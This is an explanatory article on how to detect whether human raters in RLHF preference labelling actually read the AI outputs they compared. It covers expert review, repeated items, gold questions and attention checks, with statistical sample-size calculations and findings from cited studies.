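# Detecting whether human raters checked the AI outputs they rated

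## What a preference label records and what it leaves out

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI models on people's judgements of model outputs. Developers use it for qualities they cannot write down as a formula, such as helpfulness or tact. In the most common version, a person called a rater reads a prompt and two answers to it, then picks the better answer. The rater may be a paid contractor, a crowd worker on an online platform or an ordinary chatbot user. The recorded choice is called a preference label. It does not show how carefully the rater read the answers, or whether they read them at all.

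This is still everyday work at the large AI companies. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT prompts, summarise what the user seems to want, and then rate and critique several candidate replies. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review. ConductAtlas reproduces a passage from the system card (the safety and testing document) for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 that lists "preference selection" among the tasks of workers on outside data platforms.

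### From two answers to a trained model

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a study of why raters disagree, reproduces an item from MultiPref, a public collection of about 10,000 answer pairs. In this item, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. Four raters compared a 356-word answer that goes through a list of factors with a 53-word answer that tells the user it depends on personal preference, and they did not agree.

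The rater usually marks the choice on a scale that runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, describes an early Anthropic project that used an eight-point scale. An even number of points leaves no room for a tie, so a rater who finds the answers equally good must still pick one. Developers commonly discard the strength of the preference and keep only the winner. Lambert points out that the winner is only better relative to the other answer, and both may be correct or both wrong.

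Next the developer fits a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a numerical score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r_A and r_B, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose the long necklace answer scores 2.0 and the short one 1.0. From the difference of 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that a rater prefers the long answer. Training then adjusts the scores to reduce a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the rater's choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose the long answer and 1.31 if the rater chose the short one, because the prediction was then further off. In the second case, training moves the two scores closer together. The calculation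 has no term for how the rater arrived at the choice.

The last stage uses the scores to train the model that will talk to users. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives the idealised result, in which training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/λ) and rescales. Here r is the answer's score and λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting away from the starting model. With λ at 0.5, the score difference of 1 multiplies the long answer's probability relative to the short one's by about 7.4. Training can therefore amplify an error shared by many labels. Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the pairs, but they start from the same labels.

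According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, an outside analyst typically finds the prompt, the candidate answers and the label in a preference dataset, often with a timestamp and sometimes with an identifier for the rater. Time on task, breaks and workload are usually missing, as is the reason for the choice. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on curating preference data, calls the lack of reasons a fundamental flaw in how developers design such data.

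### Four causes of a "wrong" label

If the developer wants brief answers to simple questions, a label that favours the 356-word answer to the necklace item is wrong by the developer's standard. Such a label could have arisen in at least four ways.

A rater may label answers without checking them, which produces a low-effort label. This can be a random click or a shortcut label, one that follows a surface feature such as length or position on the screen. A rater who labels this way lacks diligence, which means reading and weighing the answers before judging. Diligence doesn't require reading every word, since a rater can sometimes see by the second line that an answer is hopeless.

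Raters who read the answers can still label them wrongly if they lack the skill to judge them. HelpSteer2, another public dataset, has an item about finding a generator of the multiplicative group of integers modulo n. One answer brings in the Sieve of Eratosthenes, a method for listing prime numbers. A rater who doesn't know the mathematics could study both answers for ten minutes and still choose badly.

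A rater can read carefully, know the subject and still apply the wrong standard. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, observe that "helpful" can mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. A rater who misreads the standard can do so consistently, which makes the error hard to notice. In some projects it is unclear what would count as a misreading. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's early work with a 2022 Anthropic project whose researchers mostly let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and did not filter them by agreement.

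Lastly, the rater may like long answers. Zhang and colleagues found that raters diverged on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. They attributed over three quarters of the disagreements to causes such as level of detail, format or an ambiguous prompt, rather than to raters' mistakes. Length played a part in 38% of the disputed MultiPref pairs. This is good evidence that honest differences are common, but it is a little weaker than it looks as evidence of diligence, because the researchers inferred the causes from the disputed pairs without watching the raters. If a rater clicked carelessly on one of two answers of very different length, the researchers would see a dispute about length.

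The reason raters disagree matters because the remedies differ. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement from inattention, unclear guidelines or mistakes as noise that a project should fix, and disagreement from personal beliefs and experience as information that it should keep. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) makes much the same distinction. Better instructions will not help if a rater does not read, and a project that dismisses a rater for unusual taste loses a real opinion.

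A single label cannot establish which of the four was at work. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the simplest model of diligence, in which a rater judges each item with care at some fixed rate, the commitment rate η, and otherwise flips a coin. If η is 80% and 60% of careful raters would choose the long necklace answer, a label for that answer raises the probability that the rater took care from 80% to about 83%, and a label for the short answer lowers it to about 76%. The auditor learns almost nothing from either label. If careless raters always pick the longer text instead of flipping a coin, a label for the long answer slightly lowers the probability that the rater took care.

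Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, examined votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors choose between two models' answers. They found that "apathetic" votes, cast by visitors who do not care, were often indistinguishable from "arbitrary" votes, cast in good faith by people using different criteria. As a check, they had four committed computer science students rate answers to open-ended questions on five dimensions, with clear guidelines and no time limit. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement, the students' agreement never exceeded 0.28 and was often near zero.

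### Effort and accuracy come apart

When the right answers are known, researchers can see how loosely effort and accuracy are related. For *Worker Types and Personality Traits in Crowdsourcing Relevance Labels* (2011), Kazai, Kamps and Milic-Frayling paid 155 crowd workers to decide whether pages of digitised books were relevant to a topic. Each task held ten pages, and on average the researchers already had trusted judgements for four or five of them. They sorted the workers by their share of usable labels (not blank or "cannot judge"), their average time per task, and their accuracy on the pages with trusted judgements. The cut-offs were 60% for usable labels and for accuracy, and the median of 468 seconds for time.

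| Type | Usable labels | Time per task | Accuracy | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spammer | Low | Any | Any | 37 |
| Sloppy | High | Short | Low | 29 |
| Incompetent | High | Long | Low | 22 |
| Competent | High | Short | High | 25 |
| Diligent | High | Long | High | 42 |

Excluding spammers, 25 of the 54 fast workers were accurate, and 22 of the 64 slow workers were inaccurate. An auditor who dismissed everyone below the median time would have lost nearly as many accurate raters as inaccurate ones, and kept the 22 slow but inaccurate ones. Across all workers, the correlation between time and accuracy was 0.22, so time is only a weak guide to any one person's accuracy.

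The individual classifications are also unreliable. More than half of the workers did only one task, so their accuracy is based on a few pages. Someone guessing at random has about a 31% chance of reaching 60% accuracy on four known pages, and a 50% chance on five. Some of the workers classed as "competent" were probably sloppy workers who got lucky. Kazai and colleagues treat the types as approximations of groups and give little weight to any one worker's label.

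Some fast raters in current AI work are competent. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), raters compared pairs of stories of roughly 500 words each on six dimensions, and their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds a pair. The researchers kept the fastest rater's ratings because that person was an English major and professional reader who worked at a steady pace. They also showed that dropping those ratings changed the overall win rates by no more than 1.9 points, but this is a weaker argument, since a careless rater in a large enough group can also leave the averages almost unchanged.

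Kazai and colleagues recognised spammers, the easiest of the five worker types to spot, by their blanks and non-answers. When a preference interface requires a choice between A and B, every click yields a usable label, so spammers are largely indistinguishable from sloppy workers.

### Why raters skimp

Reading properly takes a long time. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), raters took 419 seconds on average to make a plain choice between two long answers to a deliberately hard question. At that speed a rater completes between eight and nine comparisons an hour, while a rater who clicks after thirty seconds completes 120.

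When raters are paid per item, those who spend less time on each item earn more per hour. Kazai and colleagues paid 25 cents for a task that took 560 seconds on average, or about $1.60 an hour, so a worker who halved the time doubled the rate. Pay per item is still common in research. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) paid 300 raters $3 each for a tutorial and ten comparisons. The raters often made up their minds before the end of the text. The parts they skipped were mostly late in the answers, especially in the answer they rejected. Raters who agreed with each other had covered no more of the text than those who disagreed, so some of the skipping was probably a sensible way to save time.

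Employers sometimes add time pressure. Salomons (2026), in *digital boss*, a former contractor's account of AI training work, describes timers on tasks, performance scores calculated from working time, and software that passed a task to someone else when the time ran out. This is one person's experience, but *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America report on US data workers, also lists time pressure among their complaints, along with low wages, inadequate training and unclear evaluation metrics. Inadequate training and unclear metrics could also lead to labels from raters who lack the necessary skill or misread the criteria.

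The effect of fatigue is harder to isolate. Among the diligent workers in a study by Kazai and colleagues, those who completed more tasks were less accurate (a correlation of −0.37). The researchers suggest that these workers may have been tired or felt the pay was too low for the effort, but the data cannot separate the two explanations.

Raters who skip the checking also have little chance of getting caught. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) quotes a contractor for several AI companies who described paying "zero attention to the results" and either choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst output. Finding the worst output does require reading the answers. The contractor doubted that it made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too. Companies do police the work, and Cox found that several contractors had lost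 their jobs for handing it to an AI model. Reviewers look for signs such as repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast completion, but the first two appear only in written text, such as a critique, so they can't be used when a rater only chooses between A and B.

### Why preference data are hard to audit

A supervisor can check whether a rater mislabelled a dog as a cat by looking at the photograph. Most preference labels cannot be checked this way. As Liu and colleagues put it, there is typically no "true label", because different people may legitimately prefer different answers. If an expert repeats the comparison and disagrees with the rater, the disagreement may also be a matter of taste.

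Preference datasets don't always let you compare one rater's choice with another's. In the Anthropic data that de Langis and colleagues drew their items from, each comparison had a single rater. Other public datasets merge several raters' choices into one label, according to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, so you can't tell who disagreed. The original release of HelpSteer2 also left out the items raters disagreed on most, so Zhang and colleagues had to go back to the individual judgements.

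Having new raters label the same items is a weak check on whether the original raters did the work. In the study by de Langis and colleagues, new raters matched the original labels 59% of the time, and Anthropic's researchers had reported 63% agreement with their own raters. Random guessing between two options would produce 50% agreement, so an auditor needs many items to distinguish ordinary work from guessing. Waiting for the trained model to misbehave is no better, because developers pool the labels of many raters, often with data from other sources, and Liu and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to trace a model's performance back to one person.

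An auditor therefore has to gather evidence that the label does not contain. The auditor can plant gold items, which look ordinary but have known answers, and attention checks, which tell the rater which answer to give or ask something any reader could answer. Showing the same item again later measures self-consistency, which is how often the rater repeats the first choice. Telemetry records time, scrolling, mouse movement, typing, pasting and leaving the window as the rater works. The auditor can also compare raters with one another. Peer prediction does this without known answers by scoring each rater on the statistical relation between their choices and those of other raters.

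## How many labels an auditor must inspect: the theory

An auditor needs many comparisons to distinguish a careless rater from one who is unlucky or has unusual taste. Liu and colleagues calculate how many using their model, in which a rater takes care with probability η, the commitment rate, and otherwise flips a coin.

Suppose a share p of careful raters would choose answer A. A rater with commitment rate η then chooses A with probability

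ηp + (1 − η)/2 = 1/2 + η(p − 1/2)

Carelessness pulls this probability towards one half. On the necklace item, if 60% of careful raters prefer the long answer, a rater with η = 0.8 picks it 58% of the time. If 99% prefer it, the same rater picks it 89% of the time. Carelessness is therefore much easier to detect on items where careful raters would nearly all agree.

### Agreement with an expert

In the usual check, a manager or senior rater judges a random sample of the rater's items again. Let p_e be the probability that this expert chooses A. If the rater took care, the two agree when both choose A or both choose B, which has probability p·p_e + (1 − p)(1 − p_e). This rearranges to (1 + c)/2, where

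c = (2p − 1)(2p_e − 1)

If the rater flipped a coin, the two agree half the time, whatever the expert chose. Weighting the two cases by η and 1 − η gives (1 + cη)/2 for a single item. Over many items the chance of agreement is

(1 + c̄η)/2

where c̄ is the average of c. It measures how clear the items are to both people. It equals 1 if both always see the same winner and 0 if every item is a toss-up for either of them. It falls below 0 if the expert tends to lean the opposite way from careful raters.

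Because c is a product, it drops quickly. When rater and expert each have a 60% chance of preferring the long necklace answer, c is only 0.04, and a fully careful rater agrees with the expert 52% of the time. When 77% of careful people choose the same answer on an item, c is 0.3, and when almost 99% do, c is 0.95.

Anthropic's researchers reported 63% agreement with their own raters, which gives a rough idea of c̄ in practice. Setting (1 + c̄η)/2 to 0.63 gives c̄η = 0.26. That means c̄ was 0.26 if the raters were fully careful and about 0.33 if they skipped a fifth of the items, so a c̄ of 0.3 is realistic for ordinary chatbot comparisons.

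### Agreement with oneself

Liu and colleagues propose measuring self-consistency on a random sample of repeated items. A coin-flipper repeats the first label half the time. A careful rater matches with probability 1 − δ/2, where δ is the chance that the second judgement amounts to a fresh guess. Half of those guesses match by luck, so a careful rater with δ = 0.2 reverses one answer in ten. Weighting the two cases again gives

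η(1 − δ/2) + (1 − η)/2 = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

This is the expert formula with 1 − δ in place of c̄, so the method with the larger of these two values is better.

The derivation assumes that a rater is careful either both times an item appears or neither time. A real rater may read the item the first time and click through it the second. If the rater decides afresh each time, both judgements are careful with probability η², and the chance of a match becomes 1/2 + η²(1 − δ)/2. With η = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, that is about 76% instead of 82%. An auditor using the original formula would then underestimate η as 0.64. But the lower match rate would also make a rater who skimps easier to tell from a careful one, so in this respect Liu and colleagues understate the power of repeats.

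### A worked example

An auditor wants to distinguish a fully careful rater (η = 1) from one who skips a fifth of the items (η = 0.8). The auditor accepts a 5% chance of flagging the careful rater and wants an 80% chance of flagging the other, which statisticians call 80% power. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page from the US standards agency's statistics handbook, gives a formula for this kind of one-sided test. Let q₀ be the careful rater's match rate and q₁ the match rate of the rater who skimps. The number of comparisons needed is

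N = [ (1.645·√(q₀(1 − q₀)) + 0.842·√(q₁(1 − q₁))) / (q₀ − q₁) ]²

The constants 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the bell curve that leave 5% and 20% in the tail. The handbook also recommends adding 1/(q₀ − q₁), because the number of matches is always a whole number and the bell curve only approximates its distribution.

For close calls, c̄ = 0.3, so the careful rater matches the expert (1 + 0.3)/2 = 65% of the time and the other rater (1 + 0.3 × 0.8)/2 = 62%. The two square roots are 0.4770 and 0.4854, so the top of the fraction is 0.7846 + 0.4087 = 1.1933. Dividing by the gap of 0.03 gives 39.78, and squaring gives 1,582. The correction adds 33, so the auditor must inspect 1,615 labels. The same steps give the other rows.

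| Check | Match rate, η = 1 | Match rate, η = 0.8 | Labels by the formula | With the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, close calls (c̄ = 0.3) | 65% | 62% | 1,582 | 1,615 |
| Expert, clear items (c̄ = 0.95) | 97.5% | 88% | 32 | 42 |
| Repeated items (δ = 0.2) | 90% | 82% | 105 | 117 |

The bell curve is a poor approximation when mismatches are rare, as they are on clear items. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) describes how to find an exact inspection plan. The auditor starts by allowing no mismatches and looks for a sample size that keeps both kinds of error within their limits. If there is none, the auditor allows one mismatch, then two, and so on. For the clear items here, the search ends at 45 labels and three allowed mismatches. A careful rater exceeds three mismatches 2.6% of the time, and a rater with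 η = 0.8 does so just over 80% of the time.

If each comparison takes seven minutes, as it did when raters compared two long answers to a hard question, an expert would spend about 188 hours on the close calls and about five hours on the clear items. The repeated items would take under 14 hours, paid at an ordinary rater's rate.

The required number also depends heavily on how careless the rater is. Eight repeats are enough to catch someone who flips a coin on every item. An expert working on close calls would need about 72 labels. Catching a rater who skips one item in ten takes about 411 repeats, and halving the share of skipped items roughly quadruples the number of repeats needed.

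Suppose a test has a 5% false-alarm rate, and 10 of 100 raters skip a fifth of their items. The test flags about eight of these 10, along with four or five of the 90 careful raters, so more than a third of the people it flags have done nothing wrong. If a careful rater is tested every week and the tests are independent, the rater has a 93% chance of being flagged at least once within a year.

Klie and colleagues found that annotation projects often choose an audit's sample size without calculating it, and usually choose one that is too small. If 5% of a batch of 1,000 labels are wrong and an inspector looks at 100 of them, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way. To save work, they recommend checking items one at a time and stopping once the evidence is strong enough. In their calculations, this cut the number of inspected labels by up to about half compared with estimating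 the error rate. For the repeated items above, sequential checking would need an average of about 54 repeats for a careful rater and 65 for one with η = 0.8, instead of 117, according to the standard approximation.

### The bounds on four datasets

Liu and colleagues also calculated how well any expert check could do, even one that used the true preference probability for every item. Their bound covers the sum of the two error rates, meaning the chance of passing a careless rater plus the chance of flagging a careful one. After n inspected labels, this sum is at least

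½·e^(−nD)

where D measures how different the two raters' labels look on an average item. On close calls D is tiny, so the bound falls slowly.

Liu and colleagues computed the bound for four preference datasets. For PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, inspecting 100 to 500 labels brought the combined error down to what they considered a reasonable level. Far fewer were enough for Skywork's preference collection, because most of its pairs have an obvious winner. If a rater produces 1,000 labels a week and the company checks every week, an expert would have to review a few hundred labels per rater each week. Liu and colleagues point out that a company with the budget for this could hire the experts to do the rating instead, but would then need a way to check them.

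The datasets are real, but the preference probabilities are estimates, and none comes from asking a large group of people about each pair. For PKU-SafeRLHF and Skywork, the probabilities are predictions from public reward models, adjusted to fit the recorded labels in half of the data. For HelpSteer, they come from human scores averaged over five qualities, and for UltraFeedback, from scores given by GPT-4. The results are good evidence of how the number of labels an auditor must inspect depends on how clear the items are, but weaker evidence of how divided people are about these particular pairs.

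The figures of 100 to 500 are also minimums, and a practical audit may need many more. For pairs on which 77% of careful raters choose the same answer, and the error rates in the worked example, which add up to 25%, the lower bound is 86 labels. An inspector who knew which answer most careful raters preferred, and compared the rater's labels with it, would need about 400 labels, while the expert who records only a personal preference would need 1,615.

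The gap between the last two numbers suggests an easy way to improve expert review. The company could ask the expert which answer most careful raters would choose, instead of which one the expert prefers. If the expert were always right about this, c would rise from 0.3 to 0.55 and the audit would shrink by three quarters. Real experts will sometimes misjudge what the majority would choose, so the reduction would be smaller.

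### The case for repeated items

Under the model, repeats beat expert review whenever 1 − δ exceeds c̄. On close calls with c̄ = 0.3, this holds unless careful raters reverse themselves on more than 35% of items. Liu and colleagues argue that δ should be small, since people ought to agree with themselves more than with others. They also simulated 10,000 audits for each setting and compared the error rate of repeats with the theoretical minimum for experts. This comparison favours the experts, who could not reach that minimum in practice. Repeats still did better over a wide range of sample sizes, especially on PKU-SafeRLHF, which has the most close calls. However, the simulated raters followed the model exactly, so the simulations cannot show whether real raters do.

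On very clear items the ranking reverses. With c̄ = 0.95, repeats are better only if careful raters contradict themselves on fewer than 2.5% of items. An auditor who can find enough clear items is better off using those. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) derive two requirements for a good gold item, high certainty and resemblance to ordinary work.

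The argument for repeats also relies on δ staying small when the answers are close. Suppose a careful rater has no settled opinion on a pair and decides afresh each time, choosing A with the same probability p as the population. The chance of a match is then p² + (1 − p)², which makes 1 − δ equal to (2p − 1)². This equals c for an expert with the same p, so the advantage of repeats disappears. Repeats work best when people disagree with each other but each person has a stable preference. That is plausible for questions of taste, such as whether a joke should be dry or silly, but much less so for two nearly identical summaries.

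### When δ is unknown

The auditor observes only the match rate, which depends on both η and δ. A rater with η = 0.8 and δ = 0.2 matches 82% of the time, as does a fully careful rater with δ = 0.36. An auditor who assumes δ = 0.2 and uses 117 repeats would therefore flag this careful but wavering rater about 80% of the time. Conversely, a rater with δ = 0 who skips a fifth of the items will usually pass, because they match 90% of the time, which is the rate the auditor expects of a careful rater.

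Expert review has a similar weakness. A careful rater whose taste differs a little from the expert's might have a c̄ of 0.24 instead of 0.3. This rater matches the expert 62% of the time, the same as someone who shares the usual taste but skips a fifth of the items.

Researchers rarely publish the figures an auditor would need to set δ. A systematic review of language-processing research by Abercrombie et al. (2025) found that few studies report how well raters agree with themselves. The available examples suggest that 0.2 may be too low. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a stylistic habit in research papers, one rater gave the same label on 61 of 80 hidden repeats and the other on 67 of 80. If these had been two-way choices by fully careful raters, δ would be about 0.48 for the first rater and 0.33 for the second.

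*Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) reports a much more extreme case. One expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions, then repeated the work five weeks to ten months later. The two sets of labels agreed at only 0.17 to 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For a two-way choice with equally common answers, this would mean a δ of 0.7 to 0.8. The expert had invented the labelling scheme, so unfamiliarity with it can't explain the result. But this was one person doing an unusually interpretive task over long gaps, so the result is a warning about how high δ can go, not an estimate for chatbot answers.

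A company can measure δ by giving repeats to raters it trusts, with the same kind of items and the same delay. This pilot has to be fairly large. If trusted raters match on 90% of 80 repeats, the margin of error is about ±6.6 percentage points, nearly as large as the eight-point gap the auditor hopes to detect in the worked example.

### When care varies from item to item

Liu and colleagues assume that η is the same for every item. A real rater is more likely to read short answers and skip long ones, or to read when the better answer is easy to spot. For example, half of the items might be clear (c = 0.9) and half close (c = 0.1), so that c̄ is 0.5. A rater who takes care on all the clear items and flips a coin on all the close ones has a true commitment rate of 50%. But this rater agrees with the expert 72.5% of the time, so the formula estimates η at 90%. The estimate is too high because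 the rater was careful on the items where care raises agreement most.

A rater's care can also change over time. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider the possibility that working conditions alter a rater's state during a session and systematically shift the labels. If a rater is fully careful in the morning and has an η of 0.6 in the afternoon, an auditor who samples randomly from the whole day will correctly estimate an average of about 0.8, but one who samples only the morning will find nothing wrong. The sample-size formulas also treat comparisons as independent, an assumption that Klie and colleagues say needs more testing. When careless labels come in runs, 100 items from one afternoon contain less information about the rater than 100 items spread over a month.

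Skimping may also look different from a mixture of full care and coin flips. Liu, Cai and colleagues offer an alternative in which a less committed rater is somewhat noisier on every item. It modifies the Bradley-Terry formula with a commitment parameter θ:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the true scores of the two answers. At θ = 1 the rater follows the ordinary formula, and at θ = 0 the rater guesses. At values in between, the rater still gets most obvious items right, like someone who skims both answers but would notice if one were nonsense.

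This change greatly weakens the case for auditing with clear items. With θ = 0.8, a rater matches the expert on about 95.8% of the clear items from the worked example, compared with 97.5% for a fully committed rater. (θ is not on the same scale as the coin-flip model's parameter, so a value of 0.8 does not mean that the rater skips a fifth of the items.) Telling these two raters apart takes about 710 inspected labels, up from 45 under the coin-flip model. With close calls, it takes about 2,300. Clear items are still more efficient, but their advantage falls from about 36-fold to about threefold. An auditor who passes a rater on clear items can rule out random clicking with some confidence but has learned much less about whether the rater skims.

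### When carelessness follows a rule

The most doubtful assumption is that careless raters choose at random. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) compared known spammers with other participants in two datasets. In the first, 123 people rated 350 items about AI safety on a three-point scale, and separate quality checks had marked 19 of them as spammers. The second was a survey of 207 crowd workers, 40 of whom had been marked as spammers. Most spammers gave a mix of answers similar to everyone else's. Those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer, which made their answers less random than those of careful raters.

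Neither dataset contains comparisons between two model outputs, so the proportions may not hold for that task. But giving fixed answers is at least as easy when comparing outputs, because a rater can always choose the left one or the longer one. *BA-DPO* (2026), a paper on training models directly from preference pairs, treats a preference for length as a rater-specific bias added to the score the rater gives an answer. Unlike random errors, this bias does not average out when one person labels more items.

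A rater who always picks the longer answer will pick the same one when the item is repeated, so the two labels always match. With δ = 0.2, a fully careful rater matches only 90% of the time. The auditor's formula therefore gives the rater who follows length an η of 1.25, which is impossible for a probability, and that rater passes with a better score than anyone who read the text. A rater who reads half the items and picks the longer answer on the rest matches 95% of the time. If a company paid bonuses for consistency, this rater would be more likely to earn one than a careful colleague.

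An auditor could treat perfect consistency as suspicious. If δ is 0.2, a careful rater has about a four in a million chance of matching on all 117 repeats. This test works only if the auditor knows δ well, because a careful rater with very stable opinions would also match on every repeat.

Expert review can catch the length-follower, but it takes many labels because people often choose the longer answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that a rule favouring length reproduces 57.1% of the human labels in Chatbot Arena and 57.7% of those in PRISM, another collection of human preferences. Suppose the rule also matches an expert 57.1% of the time, on close calls where a careful rater would match 65% of the time. The auditor then needs to inspect about 244 labels to distinguish the length-follower from the careful rater at the error rates used above. The formula would give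 the length-follower an η of about 0.47, as if they had read nearly half of the items.

An auditor who suspects that a rater simply picks the longer answer can do much better by choosing pairs in which the shorter answer is clearly superior. Such a rater will get nearly all of them wrong, so a handful of pairs is enough. A rater with a different rule, such as picking the answer with more bullet points, could still pass if the shorter answers also have more bullet points.

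## Planted questions: gold items and attention checks

Planted questions have known answers, so an auditor doesn't have to wonder whether a rater who gets one wrong has different taste. To get a gold item right without luck or a shortcut, a rater has to look at both outputs and judge them. But the instruction in an attention check, such as "please select Response 2", is usually a single sentence, and a rater who spots it can pass without reading either output.

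### Choosing gold items

In many crowdsourcing projects, someone picks the gold items by hand. *Assessing the quality of sources in Wikidata across languages* (2021), in which crowd workers judged the references in a public database, instead drew them at random from the study's 2,310 references, and the researchers wrote the correct answers themselves. Gold items chosen this way look like the other items because they come from the same set. The method works less well for preference labels, since many randomly chosen pairs have no correct answer. In an example from Liu, Cai and colleagues, a user asks about the history of the bed and both answers run from ancient sleeping platforms to modern adjustable beds, so a rater who read both carefully could choose either.

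Their two requirements for a good gold item, high certainty and resemblance to ordinary work, address different problems. If the correct answer is uncertain, the auditor can't tell a thoughtful choice from a random one, and a rater who loses pay over it has a fair complaint. If the item looks unusual, the rater may take more care over it than over other items, and the auditor then learns little from the score about the rest of the work.

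To find candidates, Liu, Cai and colleagues run a reward model over the pairs that are waiting for labels. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the two scores into a probability p that a rater prefers the first answer, and the certainty of the pair is

certainty = 2·|p − 1/2|

Certainty depends only on the reward margin, which is the difference between the model's scores for the preferred and the rejected output. It is 0 when the scores are equal and close to 1 when they are far apart. A margin of 2.2 gives a probability of 90%, and a margin of 9.2 gives 99.99%. The developer sorts the pairs by certainty and takes the top few dozen to a hundred.

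The gold items then have the same format as the other pairs, but the two requirements still conflict. The most certain pairs in a dataset are by definition atypical, so an experienced rater may notice that some comparisons are suspiciously easy.

Liu, Cai and colleagues checked the method by comparing a public reward model's predictions with the recorded labels in six preference datasets. Among the tenth of pairs with the most certain predictions, the prediction matched the label more than 90% of the time in most of the datasets. That is good enough to produce a shortlist of gold items but not an answer key, because if one gold item in ten had the wrong answer on file, a rater who judged everything correctly would still have a 65% chance of being marked wrong at least once in ten items. The researchers suggest that human experts review the shortlist before anyone uses it.

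The experts should also look for shortcuts. A reward model trained on unchecked labels may have learned raters' preference for long answers. If so, the longer answer will tend to win in the pairs the model is most certain about, and a rater who always picks the longer answer will pass. Appen's *Test Question Best Practices*, a guide from a large data-labelling company, recommends using roughly equal numbers of "yes" and "no" gold items. For preference labels, the equivalent would be to put the better answer on the left half the time and make it the shorter one half the time.

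Crowd workers can also produce more gold items. *How Many Workers to Ask?* (2014) proposes starting with a small trusted set, then combining several workers' answers to new items until the result is reliable. This is cheaper than paying experts. However, if many of the workers favour longer outputs, their combined answer will too, and that biased answer will become the gold answer.

### Hiding, scoring and replacing them

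On Appen's platform, a rater may first have to pass a quiz made up entirely of gold items. After that, each page of work contains one gold item by default, according to Appen's *Guide To: Test Question Settings*. If a rater's running accuracy score falls below the minimum, the platform removes the rater and disregards all their answers.

Appen recommends 50 to 100 gold items per job. A rater sees each gold item only once and has to stop when there are none left, so a job with 100 gold items and one per page limits each rater to 100 pages. The Wikidata researchers chose the size of their pool by calculating how likely a worker was to see the same gold items again. They set aside 45 of every 385 references as gold items and put two in each task of six. But if software drew the two at random for each task and kept no record of what a worker had seen, the worker would have a 62% chance of seeing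 a repeated gold item within five tasks.

*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work that recommends giving each person a number of gold items equal to the square root of the number of labels they provide, or about 32 for 1,000 labels. That rule comes from tasks such as guessing the price of a product. Thirty-two is fewer than the 45 clear items an auditor needs to catch a rater who skips a fifth of the work.

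Some gold items are flawed. If too many people miss an item and contest it, Appen pauses the job so that its owner can rewrite the item. When raters who do well on everything else keep missing the same item, the answer key is probably wrong. Appen also allows several correct answers to one item, which would suit preference scales. An auditor can accept both "A is slightly better" and "A is much better", since the item only has to test whether the rater noticed which answer was better.

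These choices determine what passing a quality check means, but published studies often don't report them. *On the State of Reporting in Crowdsourcing Experiments* (Ramírez, Sayin and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier reviews which found that most papers omit details such as the criteria for rejecting work.

### The golden-questions experiment

Liu, Cai and colleagues compared their gold items with attention checks on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. They asked 90 raters each to pick the safer answer in nine pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. Two of the nine pairs were planted. For 45 raters, these were gold items, both with an estimated probability above 99.99% that a rater would prefer the safer answer. The other 45 saw the same two pairs, each with an added sentence identifying it as an attention check and telling them which answer to select.

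The researchers then compared accuracy on the other seven items between raters who got both planted items right and raters who missed at least one.

| Planted items | Both right | At least one wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real gold items | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu, Cai and colleagues conclude that real gold items are better at separating good raters from poor ones. This is the expected result, but the experiment is too small to establish it. On seven items, the two gaps are about 0.8 and 0.5 of an item, a difference of 4.1 percentage points. The margin of error on that difference would be about ten points either way even in the most precise case, where half the raters in each group missed a planted item. The evidence that raters who fail real gold items do worse on the other items is much stronger, since an 11-point gap is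 hard to explain by chance.

The failing raters were not clicking at random either. If raters got every ordinary item right when they took care and flipped a coin when they didn't, 81.1% accuracy would mean that the failing group took care on about 62% of items, compared with 84% for the passing group. Two planted items with two options each are also a very coarse test, because someone flipping a coin would get both right a quarter of the time.

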